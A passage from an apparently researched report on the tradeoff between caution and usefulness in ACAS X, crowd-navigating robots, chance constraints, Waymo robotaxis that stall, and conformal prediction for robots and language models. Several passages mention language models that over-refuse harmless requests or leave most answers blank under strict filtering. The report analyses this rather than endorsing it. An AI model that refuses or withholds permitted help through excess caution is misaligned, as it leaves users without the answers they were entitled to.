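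To estimate the change in alerts, the researchers replayed more than 100,000 encounters from real flights and calculated what ACAS X would have advised. This is closer to real conditions, but TCAS had alerted in all of these encounters. The replay shows which alerts ACAS X would avoid, but not which new ones it would raise where TCAS did not, so the true reduction in alerts is probably smaller than estimated.

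The simulations also used a standard model of how pilots respond to both systems, so the results can't show whether pilots who get fewer nuisance alarms trust the remaining ones more. This matters because Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can suffer when pilots depart from the behaviour the system was optimised for.

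The developers had to correct the system's penalties several times. The first of the nine versions in the 2013 study reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The developers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which forbids it. The final version reversed about two-thirds less often than TCAS. Even this probabilistic design therefore contains an absolute rule. The developers added it because the ordinary penalties had allowed behaviour that no pilot could follow.

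Early versions also gave fewer alerts overall but more orders to climb or descend, a problem that a simple count of alerts would not have shown. The developers responded by raising the penalty for alerts and adding another that grew with the difference between the advice and what the aircraft was already doing. Disruptive advisories ended up 28% below TCAS's level.

### Checking ACAS X against the worst case

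Even millions of simulated encounters can miss a rare combination of speeds and altitudes, so other researchers used proofs to look for unsafe advice. They worked out each instruction's safe region, the situations in which it is certain to prevent a collision. They did this because they couldn't check the table entry by entry, which *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) estimates would involve at least half a trillion cases.

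For example, suppose an aircraft is level with an oncoming one and is instructed to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. The pilot takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of the strength of gravity, so the aircraft needs about 11 seconds to rise 100 feet. If the other aircraft stays level, the instruction is safe only if at least 11 seconds remain before the aircraft meet. If the other aircraft might climb in the same way, no amount of time is enough.

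*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the first safety theorem for ACAS X: the aircraft never collide if they start in a safe region and every new instruction is also within its safe region. The proof used KeYmaera X, which also checked the car-following rule. It took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to calculate safe regions automatically.

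When researchers compared the safe regions with an early version of the ACAS X table, they found situations where its advice failed the theorem's standard for safety. The table was not always wrong in these situations, because the standard required an instruction to prevent a collision without any later correction, whereas ACAS X is designed to wait and correct its advice. Researchers therefore added a looser standard, "safeable", for advice that a later instruction can still make safe.

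The looser standard can also be too strict. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) applied it to neural networks that give collision advice, rather than to the ACAS X table, and found thousands of violations. Some arose because the test required a network to switch from one instruction to another at an exact point. The paper proposed a version that allows the switch to happen within a small zone and leaves out some situations on the edge of danger, where many of the violations occurred. These changes could remove spurious violations, but leaving out those situations could also hide real ones, because they have the least room for error.

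A worst-case check ignores how likely an encounter is, so it can flag both mistakes and risks that the designers accepted on purpose. In the example with 10-point alerts, it could flag the decision to wait, even though waiting had the lower expected penalty. Engineers then have to find out whether the flagged decision reflects an accepted risk or a gap in the table. They can repair a gap without making the system more cautious everywhere else.

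The proofs also depend on assumptions, especially about the other aircraft. The 2021 study accounts for another pilot who acts independently, perhaps out of confusion, which is closer to what happened at Überlingen. It still assumes that the pilot who receives the advice tries in good faith to avoid a collision.

### ACAS X in service

RTCA, an American standards body, published standards for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018. Manufacturers can build to them, but the standards don't require airlines to replace TCAS. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* also lists versions for drones, helicopters and urban air taxis, and reports billions of hours of virtual test flights. Holland and colleagues planned a first flight test for August 2013, with 12 scripted types of encounter. Such tests can confirm that the system works in a real aircraft, but they are far too small to measure collision risk.

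TCAS is still in use. *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* (Morast, 2026) recommends combining it with ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, to give pilots more time. US lawmakers agreed in November to require ADS-B In after a fatal collision near Washington in January 2025 (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The bill would cover every aircraft that must broadcast its position, including military ones (Daleo, 2026, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*).

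ACAS X can use these broadcasts to choose its advisories, whereas TCAS bases its advisories on its own radio queries. The mandate would therefore give crews with TCAS a better picture of nearby traffic, but it would not improve their escape instructions. The Washington collision happened at about 300 feet, where TCAS gives no escape instructions.

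## Robots in crowds and chance-constrained planning

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a robot on the ground can stop whenever its software can't establish that moving is safe. In a dense crowd, cautious software can't establish this most of the time, so the robot may make no progress. Engineers have tried to solve this by predicting how people will react to the robot, and by replacing the worst-case guarantee with a chance constraint, which requires safety only with a stated probability.

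### The freezing robot problem

A robot's planner, the program that chooses its path, predicts where people will be and searches for a way around them. Suppose it must avoid everywhere a person could go. A pedestrian who walks at up to 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within 3 m after two seconds, a circle of about 28 m². A few of these circles can cover a room. The planner then finds no safe path and stops the robot, even though people walk through the same crowd without trouble. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010.

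Probabilistic predictions can fail in the same way. Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) points out that predictions from the Kalman filter, a common method, become less certain with every step ahead without a new measurement. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that the areas where people might be then merge and block every move the robot could make.

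More precise predictions help in a sparse crowd, but Trautman argues that even perfect ones can't solve the problem. If the planner had exact predictions of everyone's path and treated those paths as fixed, the robot would still have to go all the way around a group walking shoulder to shoulder, and in a full room there might be no free path. People get through crowds because they make room for each other. In one of his recordings, a group walking side by side spreads out to let an oncoming pedestrian through.

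A planner could simply assume that everyone will give way to the robot, but Trautman thought this would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous. He instead treated the robot as one more pedestrian and predicted everyone's paths together. His method starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

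1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how close is too close, and α sets how strongly the method rules out close encounters. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same spot, 0.40 when they are h apart and 0.99 when they are 3h apart. The robot follows its own path from the most likely combination of paths. If someone doesn't make room, new measurements outweigh the original expectation that they would, and the robot goes around them.

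### Trials in a university cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot about the size of a human torso had to travel 6 m between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, among five to thirty customers. The test area was 20 m², smaller than one pedestrian's two-second circle. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, but the planner received data on only the five most likely to collide with the robot. The researchers attempted about 800 runs over three months and completed 488.

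An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within 1 m of a person and neither was acting to avoid a collision. Runs stopped this way counted as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs at equal crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Models mutual avoidance | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Models mutual avoidance and likely destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

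The planner that predicted each person separately rarely found a safe path through the crowd. Instead, it made the robot creep along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough.

The raw percentages exaggerate the difference because this planner faced denser crowds. About 46% of its runs were at roughly 0.55 people per square metre or more, compared with 19% for the best planner. The last column estimates how the other two would have done with the same mix of densities. By that estimate, modelling mutual avoidance and destinations cut unsafe runs by about half, rather than the two-thirds implied by the raw percentages. This is rough because the best planner had only five runs in the densest crowds. Above 0.8 people per square metre, every planner consistently failed.

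The researchers also tested a simpler planner that drove straight ahead at up to 0.3 m/s and slowed down if the next half-second looked risky. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin. The researchers had already made its risk threshold as permissive as they could without making the robot unsafe, so they could not have solved this by accepting a little more risk. They did not vary the risk level of the other planners, so the trials don't show exactly how much each factor matters.

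Stopping also confuses people, who can't tell whether a motionless robot is waiting for them or switched off. The best planner kept the robot turning on the spot while it looked for a gap, which customers understood better.

### Crowd planners in 2026

ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance), a widely used method, assumes that everyone helps to avoid collisions. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) simulated it in a 3 m square. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 95% of runs with 11 pedestrians and 75% with 21, and it spent more of its time frozen in the larger crowd. The success rate of the paper's own planner, trained by trial and error, fell from 96% to 86%, and it stood still less than 1% of the time. It did this without the exact data on every pedestrian that ORCA had.

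The training method matters because a large penalty for collisions can teach a robot to freeze, much as unequal penalties teach language models to refuse. The researchers added milder penalties for getting too close and reduced them as the crowd grew denser. Two other trained planners succeeded in only 10% and 12% of runs in the densest crowd, so training alone does not solve the problem. Even the best planner failed in about one in seven runs there, and the simulated pedestrians followed fixed rules.

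*TASC* (2026) notes that real pedestrians do not reliably do their share to avoid collisions, and that ORCA fails when they don't. A planner that expects too much cooperation can therefore be as bad as one that expects none.

*HiCrowd* (2026) reports a test with real people in a science museum on a busy holiday. A robot crossed the same area 20 times, often with about 10 people around it, and neither froze nor hit anyone. With only 20 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. The robot also moved only while a supervisor held its handle, and visitors may make more room for a robot with a person beside it.

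### Chance constraints and the safety margin

Even a good model of the crowd leaves some uncertainty, and the designer has to decide how much of it to guard against. Instead of requiring g(x, w) ≤ 0 for every disturbance w in the agreed set, a chance constraint requires only:

P(g(x, w) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the largest acceptable probability of breaking the safety condition. *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (2026), a study of spacecraft, gives the example of avoiding an obstacle with a probability above 99.9%, so δ is 0.001.

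Suppose a robot plans to leave a gap m between itself and a person, and the person ends up closer than predicted by an error e. They touch if e is larger than m. If e follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ, then P(e ≤ m) = Φ(m/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Setting this to at least 1 − δ and solving for m gives:

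m ≥ σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

With a standard deviation of 0.4 m, a robot half a metre wide needs these distances:

| Accepted risk on each side | Margin | Gap needed between two people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 m | 1.5 m |
| 1% | 0.93 m | 2.4 m |
| 0.1% | 1.24 m | 3.0 m |
| None (each may move up to 3 m) | 3 m | 6.5 m |

Accepting a 0.1% risk instead of planning for the worst case more than halves the gap the robot needs, so a chance constraint can make a robot useful in a moderately busy room. But at one person per square metre, people are only about 1 m apart, and even a 10% risk on each side doesn't let the robot through, so it has to rely on people making room. In dense crowds, modelling mutual avoidance matters at least as much as the choice of δ.

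### Sharing the risk over a whole path

A 1% risk at each of 20 steps could add up to almost 20% for the whole path. Planners usually control the total with Boole's inequality, by which the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) shows how this leads to risk allocation, in which each step gets a small allowance and the allowances add up to no more than the total. If 20 steps share a 1% risk equally, each gets 0.05%, and the margin rises from 0.93 m to 1.32 m.

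If the errors at different steps are independent, the robot needs nearly all of the extra 0.39 m. But if the planner misjudges which way someone is walking, it makes almost the same error at every step, and Boole's inequality counts that one mistake 20 times. If the errors were identical, 0.93 m would be enough, and all of the extra margin would be conservatism. Dividing the same path into 200 steps would raise the margin to 1.56 m, even though the actual danger would be unchanged.

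Unequal shares can recover some of the lost space. If the robot comes near someone at only two of the 20 steps, and each of those gets almost 0.5%, the margin is about 1.03 m. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control* adjusts the shares while the system is running. *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses equal shares, which are simpler to compute.

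According to *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), approximations like these lead to overly cautious plans or make a solvable problem look impossible. In a crowd, a robot freezes again when its planner wrongly finds no solution.

### The price of robustness

Probability saves the most when many small, unrelated errors add up. Suppose a delivery robot travels along 100 stretches of corridor, and each may use up to one unit of energy more or less than expected, with an average error of zero. In the worst case, the robot needs 100 extra units. If the errors are independent, though, most of them cancel out. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the total of n such errors reaches t:

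P(total ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/2n)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.001 gives t = √(200 × ln 1000), or about 37. A reserve of 37 units therefore runs out on at most one trip in a thousand, and the other 63 units are needed only on those trips.

Bertsimas and Sim built this idea into optimisation. The designer sets a limit, Γ, on how many of the 100 quantities take their worst values together, instead of assuming that all of them do. The plan is certain to work if no more than Γ of them change. If more change, the plan can fail, but when the errors are independent and symmetric, the probability of failure is at most about exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of quantities. Setting Γ to 0 gives no protection, and setting it to 100 protects against the full worst case. The designer can calculate how much performance is lost at each value of Γ before choosing one.

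Even a reserve of 37 is conservative, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the errors. If each error were equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, a reserve of about 18 would be enough.

All these savings require the errors to be independent. If a cold battery raises energy use on every stretch by the same amount, the errors no longer cancel out. The total error is then as likely to reach 100 as a single error is to reach 1, and the saving disappears. For errors of exactly +1 or −1, even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair raises the standard deviation of the total from 10 to 33.

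### When the distribution is unknown

Designers rarely know the true distribution of errors, so the scenario approach uses recorded or simulated examples instead, much as conformal prediction uses past errors. The designer collects N independent examples, called scenarios, and picks the best plan that is safe in all of them.

To set a single margin this way, the designer takes the largest error among the N sampled scenarios. The margin leaves a risk above 1% only if all N errors missed the largest 1% of possible errors, which has a probability of 0.99 to the power N. With 299 scenarios, that probability is just under 5%, so the designer can be 95% confident that the risk is no more than 1%. The same confidence that the risk is no more than 0.1% takes 2,995 scenarios.

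A plan with more adjustable quantities needs more scenarios, because the optimiser can exploit dangers that happen to be missing from the sample. For a plan with d adjustable quantities, this many scenarios are enough to keep the risk below δ with confidence 1 − β:

N ≥ (2/δ)(ln(1/β) + d)

A 20-step plan that sets two velocity components at each step has 40 variables, so it needs about 8,600 scenarios for a 1% risk at 95% confidence. The bound also requires a convex problem, in which any blend of two safe plans is safe too. Passing a person breaks that condition, since the robot can go left or right but not through the middle. The planner therefore has to choose a side before it applies the bound.

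In the pedestrian example, the largest of 299 errors would typically be about 1.13 m, compared with the exact margin of 0.93 m, so not knowing the distribution adds about 0.2 m to the margin. The scenarios must also come from the conditions the robot will face, so lunchtime recordings are of little use for planning around a crowd running from a fire alarm.

A distributionally robust constraint protects against a wrong distribution by requiring the stated probability to hold for every distribution in a set. If the set includes every distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the margin has to be:

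m = σ √((1 − δ)/δ)

With σ at 0.4 m, this is 4.0 m for a 1% risk and 12.6 m for a 0.1% risk. Both are more than the 3 m a pedestrian could cover in two seconds, so this probabilistic guarantee is more cautious than planning for the worst case. The set is too wide because it allows rare errors larger than any pedestrian could cause. Excluding errors above 3 m would stop the guarantee from being more cautious than the worst case, but some excess caution would remain.

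*Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) combines this type of constraint with equal risk shares. Each precaution is reasonable on its own, but in the pedestrian example, using both to share a 1% risk over 20 steps would require an unusable margin of nearly 18 m.

### Objections to accepting a small risk

Critics of chance constraints object that designers guess the probabilities of rare events, which are the ones that matter most. Suppose 99% of pedestrians fit the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, but 1% are children or people in a hurry, with a standard deviation of 1.2 m. A margin of 1.24 m, meant to fail once in 1,000 passes, would fail about 2.5 times, mostly with the unusual 1%. A tester would need about 3,000 passes without a failure to confirm a 0.1% risk at 95% confidence, and few crowd experiments include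 anywhere near that many.

A chance constraint also counts all failures equally, so brushing someone's sleeve counts as much as knocking over a toddler. Designers can partly deal with this by limiting speed, since a robot moving at 0.3 m/s has about a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at 1 m/s. They can also set a much smaller δ for severe failures than for mild ones.

An optimiser may even choose a policy that fails as often as the constraint allows. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A system can fail immediately at no cost, or make an attempt that costs one unit and succeeds half the time. The constraint requires a 25% chance of success. The policy with the lowest average cost makes the attempt only half the time, which gives exactly a 25% chance of success at an average cost of half a unit.

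The researchers' solution is to minimise the resources used in successful attempts only, so that failing no longer saves anything. Always trying, which succeeds in 50% of cases, is then as good as trying half the time. They also simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with a probability of 60%. The standard method sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy. Under the new method, successful trips used 19.7 units of energy instead of 21.8, although failed trips could use more energy than before.

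Whether this matters depends on the kind of failure. Schmid and colleagues consider the standard method reasonable for a building that occasionally gets a little too warm, because the temperature can recover. A plane can't recover from a crash, so an airline shouldn't count the fuel a crash would save as a benefit.

Choosing δ is also a moral decision that no formula can make. If a robot passes 1,000 people a day and is allowed a 0.1% risk of breaking its safety margin each time, it could break it once a day on average. The owner gets faster deliveries, while passers-by who never agreed to the risk may get hurt. A worst-case guarantee involves a similar choice, because a regulator who sets the hardest braking that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety must allow for also decides which crashes the guarantee leaves out. But a chance constraint has the advantage of stating the accepted risk as a number,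 which other people can dispute.

### Robotaxis that stop in the road

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service until the next afternoon. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars freezing mid-ride. Axios also quotes a report that some had blocked emergency vehicles.

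Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check early on "out of an abundance of caution" (Waymo, 2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but they sent requests so fast that a backlog built up and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

The independence problem also arises when a company decides how many operators it needs to help its robotaxis. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. On average, 10 need it at once, and 21 operators are enough at least 99.9% of the time. But if a power cut means a third of the cars need help at once, the company needs more than 330 operators. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, describes robotaxis blocking one another and warns that a company may struggle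 to clear them if it treats each car as independent.

Waymo responded by updating its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive. Since the cars had already crossed thousands of them, many of the checks were probably unnecessary. But the number of crossings doesn't show how often a check prevented a mistake, so the update may also have removed some protection.

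Unneeded stops and sudden braking can cause harm. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, mentions test drivers and safety operators injured by sudden braking but doesn't establish how often the braking was unnecessary. In July 2026 NHTSA demanded that self-driving car companies stop their vehicles from blocking ambulances and fire engines, according to OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026).

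Waymo defends its cars by saying they are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, contrasts this claim with a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Some of the safety record may come from the same caution that makes the cars stop, but an overall crash rate doesn't show which stops were useful and which were needless.

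The cars have also been too bold. In Austin, self-driving cars have ignored police officers and illegally passed school buses, and one blocked an ambulance after a shooting in March 2026 (Texas Tribune, 2026). In November, California banned Waymo from its freeways after several incidents, including one where a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company also issued a software recall to improve how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

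If the only change were a looser risk limit, cars would get through dark junctions faster but would also be more likely to drive through roadblocks. Language models that refuse too much present a similar tradeoff.

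## Conformal prediction for robots and language models

A chance constraint is only as good as the designer's estimate of how likely large errors are. Conformal prediction bases that estimate on past errors, without assuming anything about their distribution or the model that made them. Engineers use it to draw safety zones around pedestrians, to decide when a robot should ask for help, and to delete doubtful statements from a language model's answers. Strict targets can make these systems much less useful. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that a 95% target for well-supported answers left up to nine in ten answers blank.

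### From past errors to a prediction region

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For a robot that predicts where pedestrians will be in two seconds, it works like this:

1. Collect n past cases that the prediction model did not see during training. These are the calibration set.
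2. Give each case an error score, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate δ. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. Draw a circle of radius q around each new prediction.

Suppose the calibration set has 19 pedestrians, and the errors in metres are 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.23, 0.26, 0.30, 0.34, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.52, 0.58, 0.65, 0.74, 0.88 and 1.20. For a failure rate of 10%, 20 × 0.9 is 18, so q is the 18th smallest error, 0.88 m. For 5%, it is the 19th, 1.20 m. For 1%, 20 × 0.99 rounds up to 20, but there is no 20th error, so the circle has to be infinitely large.

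Coverage is the share of cases in which a region contains the true outcome. The proof that it is at least 1−δ assumes only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It falls outside the 0.88 m circle only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. In general, the probability of falling inside is ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1−δ.

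The proof holds however bad the model is, because a worse model has larger past errors and so gets a larger circle. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores give valid regions, though useless ones. If no scores are tied, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1), so the method itself adds little caution when n is large. Most of the conservatism comes from poor predictions and from how designers combine several guarantees.

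### How many past cases it takes

The region is finite only if n is at least (1−δ)/δ:

| Acceptable failure rate | Smallest calibration set |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% shared equally over 20 time steps (0.25% each) | 399 |
| One in a million | 999,999 |

At these minimum sizes, q is the largest past error, so one unusual case can determine it. Coverage also varies with the calibration set. A designer who has 99 cases and wants a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of getting a higher one. To be 95% confident of staying below 1%, the designer needs 299 cases, the same number as in the scenario approach. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes. With a 90% target, that typically gives true coverage between 88% and 92%.

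Conformal prediction can limit either missed dangers or false alarms, depending on whether the designer collects examples of real dangers or of harmless cases. In the earlier base-rate example, the false-alarm rate had to fall to about 0.01% before half the alarms were real. To guarantee that rate, the designer needs at least 9,999 harmless cases, which are usually easy to record. To keep missed dangers below 1%, the designer needs only 99 real dangers, which can be hard to find. UCSF's five intensive care units would have taken about six months to record 99 cardiac or respiratory arrests. Neither limit controls the other kind of error, so an alarm that rarely sounds without reason could still miss most emergencies.

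Syed and Yasaei, whose filter for heart alarms uses a related statistical test, estimated that they would need about 800 expert-labelled alarms to certify a 10% limit in every run and about 4,000 for a 5% limit. They had only 1,555 for calibration. The test does add protection. When they chose the loosest setting that had met the 5% limit on past data without it, that setting broke the limit on new data in two-thirds of runs.

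### Planning around pedestrians

*Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a planner for a robot that balances on a ball, gives each moving obstacle a separate conformal radius for every future time step. A guarantee for the whole path again requires risk allocation, which makes the radii larger. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the robot's own movements. It measures how far the robot strays from its expected path and leaves that much extra room in the plan, so that the plan meets the original chance constraint.

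Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) developed an early version of this approach in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. They simulated a robot passing three pedestrians and divided an allowed failure rate of 5% equally over 20 time steps. With 2,000 calibration paths, the radius at each step was the fifth-largest past error, whereas the 100th-largest would have been enough for a single step at 5%.

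The pedestrians stayed within their circles at every step in 498 of 500 test paths (99.6%), although the target was 95%, so the circles were larger than necessary. Updating the predictions along the way partly made up for this. A robot that replanned at every step had an average penalty, based on its squared speed, 11% lower than one that kept to its first plan.

In a second simulation, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians and violated its safety distance in one of 100 runs. The guarantee for this test was looser than the 5% target. Lindemann and colleagues had too few recordings to divide the 5% among all 60 steps of each drive, so they divided it among 30. At that rate per step, the limit for the full drive is 10%. They also let the planner relax the distance rule when it would otherwise have found no solution. A planner that had to fix the whole route at the start found no safe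 path, so the freezing robot problem can occur with conformal regions too.

Later researchers found ways to shrink the regions. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives each path a single score instead of one per step. If the model mispredicts which way someone is walking, the error then counts once instead of at every step. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a score of this kind, dividing the error at each step by a scale chosen for that step and keeping the largest result. Suppose the scales are 0.1 m for the first step and 1 m for the 20th, and the calibrated limit on the score is 2.5. The circles for those steps then have radii of 0.25 m and 2.5 m, and the chosen rate applies to all 20 circles together. For a 5% failure rate, this method needs at least 19 calibration paths instead of 399, plus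 separate data for choosing the scales.

The shape of a region matters too. A symmetrical region wastes space when a model's errors are mostly on one side, and *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) warns that this can make a system unnecessarily cautious. *SCORE* (2026), a method for flying in enclosed spaces, fits the region to an obstacle's real outline, because standard shapes waste free space around irregular objects. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) argues that the margin should ideally vary with the conditions. A robot could then keep a small margin on dry ground and a large one on ice, and choose its route accordingly.

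### Robots that ask for help

It can also be unclear what a robot's user wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. Suppose a user tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model lists the possible actions as a multiple-choice question and gives each a probability.

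The error score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct action. If q is 0.7, KnowNo keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.3. If only one action is left, the robot carries it out. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, both are left, so the robot asks. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores the whole task by the lowest probability the model gave a correct action.

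The researchers compared KnowNo with a method that relies on the model's own probabilities and adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total. They first adjusted that method so that it chose correct actions as often as KnowNo did in simulation.

| Test with real robots | KnowNo asked for help | Comparison method asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, share of steps | 58% | 72% |
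| Sorting toy food, share of trials | 92% | 100% |
| Kitchen tasks | 67% | 81% |

The food-sorting robot completed 38% of its trials when it never asked for help and 74% with KnowNo, close to the 75% target. But with KnowNo it interrupted its user in nearly every trial, and each trial involved only three items. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary home might ask less often.

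A weaker language model has to ask for help more often to reach the same target. With GPT-3.5, an older model from OpenAI, KnowNo asked for help in 86% of kitchen tasks in a test without the physical robot. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, not whether the robot carries it out. In the kitchen, KnowNo had a correct plan 87% of the time but completed 76% of the tasks.

The guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly. Someone who is tired of questions and picks the first option would break it, and Ren and colleagues did not test this.

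### Deleting a language model's doubtful claims

Conformal filtering deletes claims that seem poorly supported from a language model's answer. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the original method, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024. A program splits each answer into claims and scores how likely each one is to be true. For each of the n answers in the calibration set, the designer finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are true. The ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest of these values becomes the cut-off for new answers. On average, at least a fraction 1−δ of the filtered answers contain no false claim.

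*IntroConformal* (2026) gives an example in which a model described a photograph of three baseball players. With a cut-off of 0.940, the filter deleted the claim that each player was holding a bat (0.619) and one about the players' teamwork (0.882). It kept all four true claims, which scored between 0.947 and 0.972. A slightly higher cut-off would have removed true claims as well.

A blank answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh measured how often this happens when a question requires several document searches. They used 60 questions from each of three public collections and two small, older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Depending on the model and collection, the documents fully supported 56–76% of the unfiltered answers. After filtering with a 95% target, 96–97% of answers passed, but only 4–31% of the claims remained and 10–51% of the answers had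 any content left.

The results for GPT-4o-mini differed sharply between two of the collections:

| Collection and target | Answers with any content left | Share of those fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 80% | 65% | 70% |
| Natural Questions, 90% | 32% | 74% |
| Natural Questions, 95% | 10% | 72% |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 93% | 81% |
| TriviaQA, 90% | 78% | 90% |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 48% | 95% |

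On Natural Questions, stricter targets mostly produced more blank answers. At the 95% target, more than a quarter of the answers users would see still contained an unsupported claim, so anyone who expected 95% of those answers to be reliable would be badly misled. On TriviaQA, stricter targets did make the visible answers more reliable. The results probably differ because the score measures how closely a claim matches the question and the documents, which separates supported claims from unsupported ones better in some collections than in others.

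Some of the loss comes from small calibration sets. With 30 calibration questions, the cut-off for a 95% target is the highest of the 30 values, which gives average coverage of 30/31, or 96.8%. A larger set would allow a slightly lower cut-off. The loss should also be smaller with newer models. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains that the amount a filter can keep depends on how many false claims the model makes and how well the score detects them.

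Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also found many blank answers at high targets. Small models built to check whether a text supports a claim did the scoring as well as large language models, or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Deleting claims one at a time can also ruin an argument, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a variant that keeps the reasoning intact by mapping which claims depend on which. The variant needs a correct map, which may not be available.

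A model can instead abstain from answering the whole question. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with guarantees for both how often the model answers and how often it is right. The guarantee on how often it answers limits overcaution directly, which most safety guarantees do not. In the paper's experiments, 75% of the answers the model chose to give were correct. Abstention is meant to prevent mistakes, whereas the refusals of harmless requests described earlier are meant to prevent misuse, but both leave the user without an answer.

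### Groups that an average can hide

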